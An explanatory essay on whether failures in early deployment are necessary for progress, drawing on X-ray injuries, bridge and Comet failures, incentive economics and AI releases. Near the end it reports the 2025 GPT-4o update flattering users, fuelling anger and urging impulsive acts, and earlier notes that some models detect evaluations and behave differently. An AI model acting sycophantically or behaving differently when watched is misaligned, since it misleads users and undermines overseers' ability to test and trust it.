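# Is failure in early deployment necessary to technological progress, and should it be tolerated in AI systems?

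## What the argument claims

Early deployment is the first use of a technology outside the laboratory, by real users or on real systems, while people still know little about its faults. A failure is any outcome in which a technology does not do what its makers intended, or causes harm, whether or not anyone notices at the time. Many engineers, economists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that technologies improve by failing in use, as when engineers built better bridges, boilers and aircraft after earlier ones collapsed, burst or crashed. Others reply that those failures were small enough for people to survive and study, and that the failures of AI systems may not stay that small.

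### Three claims in one

People tend to state the case for putting up with early failure in one breath. It contains three claims:

- Inevitability: some failures will happen in early deployment whatever anyone does beforehand.
- Learning: failure in use teaches things that nothing else can teach.
- Toleration: people should therefore let technologies into use before anyone has shown them to be safe, and accept the failures that follow.

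Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering*, an account of a 2012 lecture by the engineer Henry Petroski, combines the inevitability and learning claims in saying that being wrong is "not only inevitable — it's vital". Petroski's example was the Titanic. If the ship had missed the iceberg, he argued, every safe crossing would have strengthened the belief that it could not sink, rival builders would have copied its faulty bulkheads and carried fewer lifeboats, and eventually one ship of a whole fleet would have sunk. This supports the learning claim fairly well, because success really was hiding the fault. It supports the inevitability claim only over the long run, since the Titanic itself might have had a lucky career. Nobody infers from the example that the owners were right to sail with too few lifeboats.

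An unavoidable failure can teach engineers nothing, because it repeats one they already understand or because it destroys the evidence of its cause. The learning claim therefore also requires that use expose faults that no experiment or calculation would have exposed in time. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer may differ for bridges, drugs and software.

Even if people learn from early failures, it also doesn't follow that they should tolerate them. Researchers could learn about poisons by feeding them to healthy people, but no ethics committee would allow it. The harm done in learning a real lesson may outweigh the lesson's value, or fall on people who never consented to it. Nor does it follow that failures should be tolerated because they are inevitable. Some drunk drivers will always kill someone, and states still prosecute them. One can also reject the learning claim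 and still accept early failures because the technology does more good than harm from the start, so refuting that claim would not settle what to tolerate.

Policy writing can move quickly from the claim that people learn from failure to the claim that failure should be tolerated. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that precautionary rules treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", and that forbidding trial and error (acting before the risks are fully known and correcting mistakes as they appear) limits the benefits that usually come from it. It may well be right about the benefits lost to prohibition, but a case for toleration also has to count the harm that the errors do.

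The learning claim has two parts. Failures may reveal better techniques, as when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted itself apart in 1940 and engineers came away with new safety measures. They may also reveal better goals. In 1896 Thomas Edison was trying to make a lamp out of an X-ray tube by lining the glass with a fluorescent chemical. After his assistant Clarence Dally lost his hair and his flesh began to ulcerate, Edison decided that the lamp "would not be a very popular kind of light" and abandoned the goal rather than improving the design, according to his recollection in AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim?* (2019).

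These two parts probably need different evidence. An engineer who knows what counts as working can often find a better technique on a test rig. A mistaken goal is harder to catch that way, because the people who design the test usually share the goal. Edison's lamp is a slightly awkward case for the view that mistaken goals come to light only in public use, because he gave up his mistaken goal while he was still developing the lamp.

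### From a failure to an improvement

For a failure to improve anything, at least five things have to happen. The failure has to leave someone able to try again. Someone has to notice it and trace it to a cause. The finding has to reach people who can act on it, and those people have to act.

A failure leads to an improvement only if all five steps succeed. If each one succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of failures would lead to an improvement (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why many failures may yield few lessons. Survival also differs in kind from the other four steps, because they can be retried only if it succeeds. For example, investigators who miss a cause after one failure may find it after a later one.

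### The early X-ray workers

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and experimenters were injuring themselves within months. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) records one who produced a bald patch while trying to detect a coin through his head, and many more who burnt their hands within the first year. Anyone with the money could buy the equipment. *In the Name of Science* (Herzig, 2001) describes a Columbia student, Herbert Hawks, who demonstrated a powerful machine in a New York department store for two to three hours a day. After four days he had to stop, and two weeks later the skin came off his hands. People noticed these quick injuries early, and by the end of 1896 most of the prominent electrical, medical and scientific periodicals had put X-ray burns on their front pages.

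*Radiation‐induced tissue damage and response* explains that even an ordinary radiation burn, unlike a burn from heat, appears only after a latent period. Skin cancers from X-rays took far longer. In *Early X-ray workers*, Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) used the biographies in a book of honour for radiation victims to identify nearly 200 people who had died of these cancers. Where the biographies gave dates, chronic dermatitis set in on average 8.5 years after the person first used X-rays, the diagnosis of cancer or the loss of a first finger came after 19.5 years, and death after 30. Individual times varied widely, and the averages cover only people whom the disease killed. Several of these operators had thought themselves immune because they had worked for years without visible harm. When their skin broke down, they had often received the dose responsible many years earlier,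 and giving up the work did them little good.

Tracing the injuries to a cause took about four years. One writer blamed the rays in print in 1896, but Doll lists many other proposed causes, including electric charges, ozone, ultraviolet light and platinum particles from the tube. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, a Denver doctor named Stover told his colleagues in February 1898 that the main cause was the kind of current operators fed to the tube, and that nobody who used a static machine instead of an induction coil need fear a burn. He also gave sound advice against long exposures and standing too close. His evidence for his claims about the current was that he had stood some thirty times for fifteen minutes with his chest a couple of inches from the tube and felt fine. Given the delays that Kemerink and colleagues later measured, his good health in 1898 was almost worthless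 as evidence of safety.

In 1900, a set of experiments on rats convinced most people of the cause. This matters for the learning claim because injuries in use had shown that something was wrong, but more injuries of the same kind did not show what it was. The laboratory experiments did, and somebody could presumably have run them four years earlier.

The finding then spread poorly. William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had confirmed the rat results, published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging smaller exposures and suggesting protective measures, but according to Lambert, in *Radiation*, his cautions often went unheeded. Mihran Kassabian, a Philadelphia X-ray specialist who was slowly dying of his injuries, played them down in public because he feared for the new field's reputation. AuntMinnieEurope adds that he entered hospital for his first operation under an assumed name.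 He had published a warning in a professional journal, however, so his colleagues at least had the chance to know. Two decades after the rat results, the dentist Eller bought an X-ray machine and was told repeatedly by the sellers that he needed no lead screen. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator* (1920), he reports that his fingers began to blister after a year of use. He described his case to an eminent X-ray specialist in Baltimore, who had himself lost a finger or two and was sure that Eller did not have an X-ray burn. Eller's hands healed once he stopped using the machine. His injury is a fair example of a failure that teaches only its victim, because medicine learned nothing new from it.

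Some people who knew of the danger did not act on it, or responded oddly. Dally tested X-ray tubes by putting his own hand in front of them every day, his doctor told a reporter in an article reproduced by Today in Science History. When his left hand became swollen and painful, he switched to the right. He died in 1904, after surgeons had removed both arms. In Britain, the Röntgen Society recommended a code of practice in 1915, but few operators seem to have taken notice. International rules followed in 1928 and a numerical dose limit in 1934. Part of that delay was technical, because there was no agreed unit of exposure for setting a limit until 1928.

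Still, X-ray work did become safer, and much of the gain came before the formal rules. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that a person who took up X-rays in 1896 had a more than 10 per cent risk of eventually dying from them, against 1 to 2 per cent for those who started between 1900 and 1908 and almost nothing by 1935. They call their figures for 1896 somewhat speculative, but the fall is too large for that to explain it. The book of honour contains 404 biographies, and it leaves out patients. So trial and error worked here, but slowly and through harm that nobody had agreed to in advance.

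Herzig's history complicates the claim that failure should be tolerated, because it suggests that people who tolerate failure too warmly may lose the urge to correct it. She argues that ignorance explains only part of the toll of early X-ray work, since so many investigators carried on after the warnings. Educated Americans of the period commonly assumed that all progress requires suffering, and the profession honoured its mutilated members as martyrs, which helped to protect it from criticism over needless deaths. Patients were less forgiving, and from 1900 on some of them sued, which forced X-ray experts to respond. Herzig's account is cultural history and does not measure causes, so it should not carry too much weight.

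By the 1930s specialists believed they had made radiation safe because they had stopped the damage they could see, but they had all missed leukaemia. In 1944 a researcher named March compared the death notices of American radiologists with those of other physicians. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57 per cent of the 173 radiologists' deaths with a known cause, and for 0.44 per cent of more than 50,000 deaths among the others. No single case could have revealed this difference, so finding it required counting deaths.

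### Where an AI system can fail

A technology can fail in the laboratory, while its makers are still building it; in a test, under conditions they have set; in limited use, with a small number of real users or real tasks; and in general use, when almost anyone can get it. Early deployment covers limited and general use while the technology's faults are still poorly known. X-rays went from a physicist's laboratory to a department store in under a year, with almost no testing or limited use in between.

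AI failures are usually failures of a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data. Ordinary software instead follows rules that programmers wrote. An agent is an AI system, built around a model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An evaluation is a test of a system's abilities or behaviour under set conditions, usually before release. Release is when a developer makes the system available to people outside the company. It can begin either limited use, by a handful of customers, or general use, by the whole public.

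The boundaries between these stages are not always clear. A developer that sets an agent to work on its own live computer systems has begun limited use, even if it has released nothing. An agent that reaches somebody else's systems during an evaluation has left the test, whatever its developers intended. Some official guidance also divides the stages differently. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts testing and deployment under one heading, ahead of operation and monitoring. That may suit people who manage an agent from day to day. But anyone asking whether failure in use is necessary has to keep testing and deployment apart, because the learning claim is that faults appear in deployment that did not appear in testing.

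Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a clear example of a test that overstated how well a tool would work. The tool, from the medical software company Epic, was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and so had already started treating the sepsis. That information was in the past records used for testing, and it improved the tool's results. It was not available in hospitals, where the prediction has to come before the treatment. The test was as much at fault as the model, and a better test might have caught the problem. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, a newer difficulty that Stover's apparatus did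 not present.

Most of the dispute over AI concerns one of the five steps. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky held that whole societies become safer through trial and error. AI developers make a related case for iterative deployment, in which they release increasingly capable systems and use each release to make the next one safer. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in a passage posted by Willison (2023), wanted the technology to have "early and frequent contact with reality". Critics doubt the step of survival. They expect a first critical try, the first occasion on which an AI failure would be irreversible for humanity, and a lesson from that failure would come too late to use. Others would let failures happen but try to keep the early ones small. These camps disagree partly about values, but much of their disagreement is about facts: whether testing before release can find the problems that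 use reveals, whether organisations learn from the failures they see, how large an AI failure can be, and whether delay would make the eventual failure smaller or larger.

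## How failure and experiment produce working techniques

The claim that people learn from failure is easiest to check where everyone agrees on the goal. A bridge should stay up and an aircraft cabin should hold its air, so the only doubt is about how to build them. Petroski, who used the Titanic as his example, argued in several books that engineers learn this mainly by studying structures that failed. It is a separate question whether those structures had to fail while people were using them.

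### A design as a hypothesis

Petroski writes in the preface to *To Engineer Is Human*, his first book on the subject, that design has "as its first and foremost objective the obviation of failure" (quoted in a review by the computer scientist Groce). A designer thinks of the ways a structure might fail and finds a way to prevent each one. The finished design is in effect a hypothesis that the structure will bear every load ever placed on it. Petroski points out that no number of supporting cases can prove such a hypothesis, because the one case that would refute it may not have come up yet.

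A structure's safety margin is the gap between the load it can bear and the greatest load it will meet. Years of traffic crossing a bridge show only that the margin has stayed above zero so far. A bridge six times as strong as it needs to be and a bridge barely strong enough look the same to the people driving over them. John Roebling gave the Brooklyn Bridge a safety factor of six. After his death, his son discovered that a supplier had slipped substandard wire into the cables, a weakness nobody could have detected by watching the bridge. The wire stayed because it only lowered the factor to five, according to a London Review of Books review of a later book by Petroski.

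Safety margins cost money and their benefit is hard to see, so designers have a reason to trim them. While every bridge is standing, an engineer who proposes a slightly lighter one can cite the whole record in support. In the lecture that Northwestern Engineering describes, Petroski traced this process from Roebling's Niagara Bridge of the 1850s, which carried trains and withstood storms. It relied on weight, stiffness, stays (slanting cables that steady the deck) and trusses (rigid frameworks). Roebling's successors pared these features away, and each lighter bridge that stood seemed to justify the next, until one fell and showed where the margin had run out. Petroski thought the profession forgets such a lesson in about thirty years.

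This explains well why engineers learn more from a failure than from another success, but the failure doesn't have to happen in use. An engineer can also find where a beam's margin ends by breaking it in a laboratory, and one of Petroski's own chapters is titled "Success is foreseeing failure". Whether use was needed depends on what engineers could have known beforehand in each case.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

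Leon Moisseiff designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, using deflection theory, a method of calculating how a suspension bridge's cables and deck bend together under load. His design fully met the accepted theory of the day and was extremely slender. According to the state transport department's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, the deck was 8 feet deep, 1/350 of the length of the main span, and the span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, which no earlier designer had attempted.

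Moisseiff allowed for wind only as a static force, meaning a steady push. The three engineers who investigated for the federal government found mainly that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces designers usually considered, and that it failed because the wind made it oscillate (reproduced in Griggs, 2022, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). Nobody had worked out what would happen once the wind moved the deck and the deck's movement changed the wind's force on it.

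In rough outline, wind hit the solid girder along the edge of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's deck and broke up into swirls, which lifted the deck and let it drop. Shortly after 10 a.m. on 7 November 1940, a band on the north cable slipped at mid-span, dividing the cable into two unequal lengths, and the deck began to twist as well as rise and fall. Each twist created new swirls in time with the deck's motion, and these twisted it further, a process engineers call torsional flutter. The deck took in energy from the wind faster than it could lose it, so the twisting grew until the structure broke. WSDOT adds that experts still disagree about parts of this explanation.

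The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was not necessary for finding its fault, because a test on models had already found it. The deck had been bouncing for months, and neither tie-down cables nor hydraulic buffers had stopped it, so the bridge authority asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor, to study models in a wind tunnel. The American Physical Society recounts that his models occasionally twisted, and that he and his colleagues agreed that the same motion on the real bridge "would be the end of the bridge".

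It is harder to say the same of use in general. The authority ordered the wind-tunnel work because the finished bridge was visibly oscillating, so a mild failure in use led to the test that predicted the severe one. But engineers already had other warnings. The Golden Gate and Bronx-Whitestone bridges had both oscillated in the wind and needed modifications, according to the engineering history *Suspension Bridges*. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch of Columbia University published a review of more than a century of suspension-bridge failures and wrote that the profession's difficulties with wind were not new and "had simply been forgotten". An engineer who had read the records of those failures in 1938 would have had enough reason to test a model in a wind tunnel.

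Engineers could have avoided flutter without understanding it. Clark Eldridge had not identified the danger, but his earlier design for the same crossing had a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, which gave it an old-fashioned margin of safety. Engineers who have studied his plans believe that his bridge would still be standing.

The collapse ended the fashion for ever lighter and more flexible bridge spans, and the United States government now requires a wind-tunnel study, using a three-dimensional model, for every bridge built with federal money. Othmar Ammann, one of the three investigators and a leading designer of such bridges, said that the failure had given engineers invaluable information. Farquharson's laboratory already had some of that information, and the collapse mostly made it impossible to ignore. The collapse killed no people, only a dog in an abandoned car.

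### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet is a harder case for anyone who would rather rely on tests, because its makers tested it extensively. In May 1952 it became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. To be economical it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as the airliners of the day, and its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the court of inquiry into the crashes, records that the company therefore designed the cabin to a higher strength than any country required and pumped test sections up to twice their working pressure.

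The company expected that last test to rule out metal fatigue, in which a crack grows under repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal. An airliner's cabin swells slightly on every flight and shrinks back on landing. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements, believed that a cabin that had survived double pressure undamaged would never fail from fatigue in service. By 1952 specialists had begun to doubt this, so in 1953 de Havilland repeatedly applied the ordinary working pressure to the front test section. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. The company wanted the aircraft to last for about 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the result seemed amply reassuring.

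On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and its only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wings. De Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 test cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. The airline made dozens of modifications to the planes and resumed passenger flights on 23 March, with the cause still unknown. Sixteen days later another Comet, which had made 900 flights, crashed near Naples.

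The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin. His staff lowered a used Comet's cabin into a tank and filled both with water. To simulate each flight, they pumped more water into the cabin until it reached flying pressure, then released the pressure. They repeated this while bending the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses, whereas a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the crack began.

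The cabin of the aircraft in the tank split open from the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real and 1,830 simulated. Engineers then fixed strain gauges near the windows and estimated the stress at the edge of the skin at 43,000 pounds per square inch, about two-thirds of what the metal could stand. De Havilland's calculated figure of 28,000 was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it did not show the higher stress at the point where a fatigue crack could start.

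The main reason the 1953 test gave 18,000 pressure cycles seems to be that de Havilland reused a cabin section it had already taken to double pressure in a strength test. At the window corners, where the stress was highest, the metal had stretched slightly and stayed stretched. When the pressure returned to normal, those corners carried less of the load than they would have in an untouched cabin. The strength test had therefore made the section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. The court called this overloading at least a partial explanation. A stiff bulkhead closing off the section's open end, near the windows, may also have changed the stresses there.

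The 1953 test had a second weakness, which would have mattered even with a fresh specimen. Structures built to the same drawings vary, and when the stress is high the strongest may last at least nine times as many cycles as the weakest. A cabin that survived 18,000 cycles could therefore have had sister aircraft that would fail at 2,000. The same variation helps to reconcile the tank result with crashes at 1,290 and 900 flights. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around a third of what he took to be the average life. But he had no other cause to suggest, and the wreckage from Elba supported the tank result. During the Farnborough investigation, before Tye spoke at the hearings, an Italian fishing boat had brought up a piece of the aircraft's roof, in which experts found fatigue beside a bolt hole near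 a window corner. Investigators had no wreckage from the Naples crash to examine, so fatigue remains an inference in that case.

A test could have found this fault first. Engineers already tested pressure vessels with water, and the tank work began within two months of Hall's decision. The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954), a newspaper report of the hearings, says a lawyer asked a Farnborough expert named Walker how long a Comet cabin could safely fly, given that result. Walker replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all." If somebody had put an untouched cabin in the tank in 1951, the passengers would probably have lived.

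De Havilland could have found the flaw in its test before the crashes by testing a second specimen. A defender of the learning claim can answer that nobody knew which test to run until the crashes showed that the company's was wrong, and the court did hold that de Havilland had followed good practice as engineers then understood it. But wings of other transport aircraft had failed from fatigue between 1949 and 1951, and de Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry he had been aware that overloading a specimen might lengthen its life. He had judged the margin large enough for this not to matter.

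The first crash, near Elba, wasn't enough to reveal the fault either. The people responsible suspected the wrong causes, modified the fleet and sent it back into service. Hall turned his attention to the cabin only after a second crash in similar circumstances, because the modifications had seemed to remove most other explanations. The tank tests then showed how many flights a cabin could be expected to make before it split, which neither crash had shown directly.

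Testing changed afterwards. The court recommended using two complete cabins, one for steady loads and one for repeated loads, so that the first test could not spoil the second. *Research and Testing* (1963), a notice in *Aircraft Engineering and Aerospace Technology*, reported that the main structure of de Havilland's next jet airliner, the Trident, had completed 40,000 simulated flights in a water tank without any sign of fatigue.

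### Why trying pays when most trials fail

Nobody at de Havilland wanted a cabin to burst in service, but an experimenter expects most of her attempts to fail and makes them anyway. This can be sensible, as a small example shows.

Suppose someone has ten periods of work ahead. A known method yields 5 in each. A new method will yield either 10 in every period, with probability 0.3, or 2 in every period, with probability 0.7. She can find out which only by trying it, and one trial is enough.

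On average the new method yields 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 in a period, which is less than 5. If she had only one period left, she should stick with what she knows. Over all ten periods, never trying the new method gives her 10 × 5 = 50. If she tries it once and then keeps whichever method is better, there are two possibilities:

- The new method is good. She keeps it for all ten periods and gets 10 × 10 = 100.
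- The new method is bad. She gets 2 in the first period, goes back to the known method for the other nine, and ends with 2 + 9 × 5 = 47.

Her average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 47 = 30 + 32.9 = 62.9. That is 12.9 more than she would get without trying, even though the trial fails seven times in ten.

This is because a failure loses her 3 once, while a success gains her 5 more in every period. With ten periods left, one trial is worth making if the new method has more than a 3/53 chance (about 6 per cent) of being better. Trying is more worthwhile when more periods remain or more people can copy a success.

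This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that she can go back to the old method. If a bad trial ended her work, leaving her with only the 2, trying would average 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 2 = 31.4, well below 50. The second is that one period is enough to tell a good method from a bad one. Passengers flew in Comets for twenty months before the crash off Elba, and throughout that time the aircraft looked like a 10. Each safe flight lengthened the cracks, so the chance of disaster grew along with the record of success.

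### Paying people to experiment

In the example, the person who decides to try also receives the result, but usually one person does the work and another pays for it. In *Motivating Innovation*, the economist Manso (2011) asked what kind of contract would make a worker experiment in that situation. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period, the worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is uncertain. The new method at first seems less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but a single success would make it seem more likely to succeed.

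Leave pay aside for a moment. Let *p* be the conventional method's chance of success, *q* the new method's expected chance at the start, and *r* its expected chance after one success. If the worker cares only about total output, trying the new method is worthwhile when

*q* ≥ *p* − *p*(*r* − *p*) / (1 + *r* − *p*).

The amount subtracted on the right is how much it is worth giving up in the first period to gain information. If *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.125/1.25 = 0.4, so a method expected to work 40 per cent of the time is worth trying even when the alternative works 50 per cent of the time.

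If the employer pays a bonus for every success, the worker will tend to choose the conventional method, because it is more likely to succeed in the first period. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging experiment has the employer tolerate or even reward early failure and keep the main reward for later success. Strangely, this means a worker who succeeds and then fails should earn less than one who fails twice.

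This is less strange given the same numbers. A worker who always uses the conventional method produces each of the four possible records (two successes, two failures, or one of each in either order) with probability 0.25. An experimenter keeps the new method if it works and otherwise goes back to the old one. He succeeds twice with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, fails and then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and fails twice with the same probability. He succeeds and then fails with probability 0.1. Only that last record suggests the worker never experimented, so an employer who wants experiments shouldn't pay for it.

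An employer who tolerates early failure still needs a contract that discourages shirking, because a worker who does nothing will also fail early. That is why the later reward matters. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal deters idleness but also pushes people towards safe methods. His results come from a small mathematical model, though he cites some early evidence for them, including a laboratory experiment and a finding that firms are more innovative when their venture capitalists tolerate failure.

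The best-known evidence from research careers comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared American life scientists under two funding systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) expects specified results, reviews its grantees after a short time and is unforgiving at renewal. According to MIT News, NIH grants last three to five years and stop immediately if not renewed.

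The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing well, the economists compared them with two groups with similarly strong records, 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects. They weighted the comparison scientists so that as a group they resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed over time. They counted papers among the most cited 5 per cent and 1 per cent in their fields. To measure whether scientists were trying new things, they checked how often they began to use new subject keywords for their articles.

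The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and their research moved in new directions, as Manso's model predicts. However, the two systems differ in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of longer horizons and greater freedom. HHMI's selectors may also have spotted promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, and weighting can't correct for that.

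The toleration claim depends most on who bears the losses when these experiments fail. When an HHMI scientist's idea doesn't work, the scientist loses some years and the institute loses some money, but both knew this might happen when they entered the arrangement. In the ten-period example, too, the experimenter herself gets the disappointing result of 2 after a bad trial. Suppose every bad trial also did 20 worth of damage to a stranger. The average damage would be 0.7 × 20 = 14, which is more than the 12.9 the experimenter gains by trying. She would still want to go ahead, even though everyone taken together would be worse off.

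Much of engineering lies between these cases. Groce remarks that only software engineers routinely expect their products to fail in the field and to be repaired afterwards. Users bear some of the harm from these failures, but with most programs it is only an annoyance. The 29 passengers on the Elba flight died in an aircraft with a valid certificate of airworthiness, and they had no reason to think they were taking part in an experiment. Manso's argument gives an employer good reason to forgive a designer whose cabin bursts in a test tank, but it does not justify putting the cabin into service before somebody has tried to burst it.

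## How failures change what a technology is designed to do

Failures in use may lead makers to correct what a product is meant to do, as well as how it does it. Everyone who worked on the Comet agreed that its cabin should hold air. But the makers of many products are also partly wrong about what the product should do, and they may find this out only when people use it in ways they didn't expect.

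### Learning by using

The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave this kind of learning its usual name, "learning by using", in 1982. Hudson's *Learning-by-doing* quotes a summary of how Rosenberg distinguished it from learning by doing. Learning by doing is how a manufacturer gets better at making a product, while learning by using is how the people who operate the product get more out of it by changing how they run it. For example, an airline's maintenance costs for a jet engine might fall to 30 per cent of their initial level after ten years of use.

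Cheaper maintenance is still an improvement in method. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) helps show whether users also change what they want. It studied two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Through interviews, von Hippel and Tyre found 27 problems that appeared after installation, were serious enough to merit repair and had a known cause. Of these, 22 had surprised both the developers and the users.

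In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed while engineers were designing the machine. For example, the factory had sent the developers sample boards that happened to be green, so nobody discovered in the laboratory that the placing machine's camera could not read light yellow ones. In ten of the 15 cases, the designers had the relevant information but did not see that it mattered. In one of these, they knew the boards would carry solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because using solder would have meant complying with rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways off the mounds of paste. These were all faults of method, since what people wanted from the machine had not changed.

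Another five problems arose because users, after working with a machine, wanted something different from what they had originally specified. Operators and designers had both assumed that anyone correcting a component's position would type in new coordinates. Corrections turned out to be frequent and retyping was a nuisance, so the operators started using an obscure command, several menus down, that moved a part over by a given amount. They then asked the designers for a more convenient version. No interview beforehand would have produced this request, because the operators did not yet know they would want it. (The last two problems came from engineers who changed other parts of the production line.)

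About a quarter of the surprises concerned the goal. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the case for learning through use is strongest for these five. Von Hippel and Tyre think designers could foresee many of the other problems if they were willing to pay for a more complete simulation, but are very unlikely to find out by other means what people will decide to change once they have the machine. However, these machines were installed in the company's own factories, so the company that built them bore the cost when one stopped.

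### Form follows failure

Petroski argued more broadly in *The Evolution of Useful Things* (1992), proposing that "form follows failure" replace the designers' maxim "form follows function". *Form Follows Failure* (Petroski, 1992), an essay adapted from the book and published in Invention & Technology, describes how new products evolve in response to the shortcomings of existing ones, with the drinks can as one example.

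Early drinks cans were sealed steel cylinders, much like food cans. Opening one with a food-can opener would probably have spilled the beer and left a jagged rim, so manufacturers developed the church key, which punches a wedge-shaped hole. Drinkers still had to have a church key to hand. In the 1960s, Ermal Fraze's zip-top removed that need with a metal tab that drinkers tore off the can and threw away.

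The zip-top opened a can without a tool, but its tabs littered streets and beaches and cut people. In 1974 the New York Times reported that swallowed tabs were becoming a serious medical problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Some bartenders disliked the sharp edge so much that they turned the can over and opened the bottom with a can opener. Daniel Cudzik, an engineer whom Reynolds Metals hired in 1972, designed the modern tab, which stays on the can, according to Studio 360's *Design For the Real World* (2011). A can now had to open without a tool and leave nothing sharp behind.

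A careful designer in 1960 could have worked out that loose tabs from drink cans would end up on the ground. How many there would be, and what they would do to people, including some who had never bought the drink, became clear once the cans were in use.

The graphic designer Paul Rand, reviewing the book in *Object Lessons* (PaulRand.design), thought Petroski's slogan was questionable. One problem is that it can explain almost anything, because anything a new product improves can later be described as a failure of the old one. The can example still fits a more modest claim, that complaints about an existing product can give designers a requirement they had not written down.

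### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a model that writes text. OpenAI's staff had paid particular attention to influence operations, which use misleading material to try to sway public opinion. The company's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common.

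OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce because propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs then showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can amplify misleading content or draw more people to it, might be the greater risk.

OpenAI also changed how it measured safety, and with that its working definition of a safe model. Some existing academic tests covered only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write. Others left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. The company developed new measures of toxicity and new classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and used both to improve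 the training data.

OpenAI maintained that it could not have gained these insights without real-world deployment. That is probably true of how common each misuse was, since nobody can count misuses that have not happened. It is less convincing for the kinds of misuse, because racist role-play is easy to imagine in advance. OpenAI also conceded that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. The original fear of influence operations may still have been sound, because OpenAI could report only the misuse it caught, and competent propagandists try to avoid detection. The lesson about length came from a deliberately small trial, so it did not require a failure in general use.

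### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were then using every week. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, but the updated model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

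The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers to prompts, the developer scores each answer with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

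OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to its signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.70. It does so whenever thumbs carry more than three-sevenths of the weight, even though neither signal has changed and each is still informative.

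OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and the company compared their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new model liked it. This should not have reassured OpenAI, however many users were in the test, because the company had trained the model partly to earn approval and then judged the model partly by that approval.

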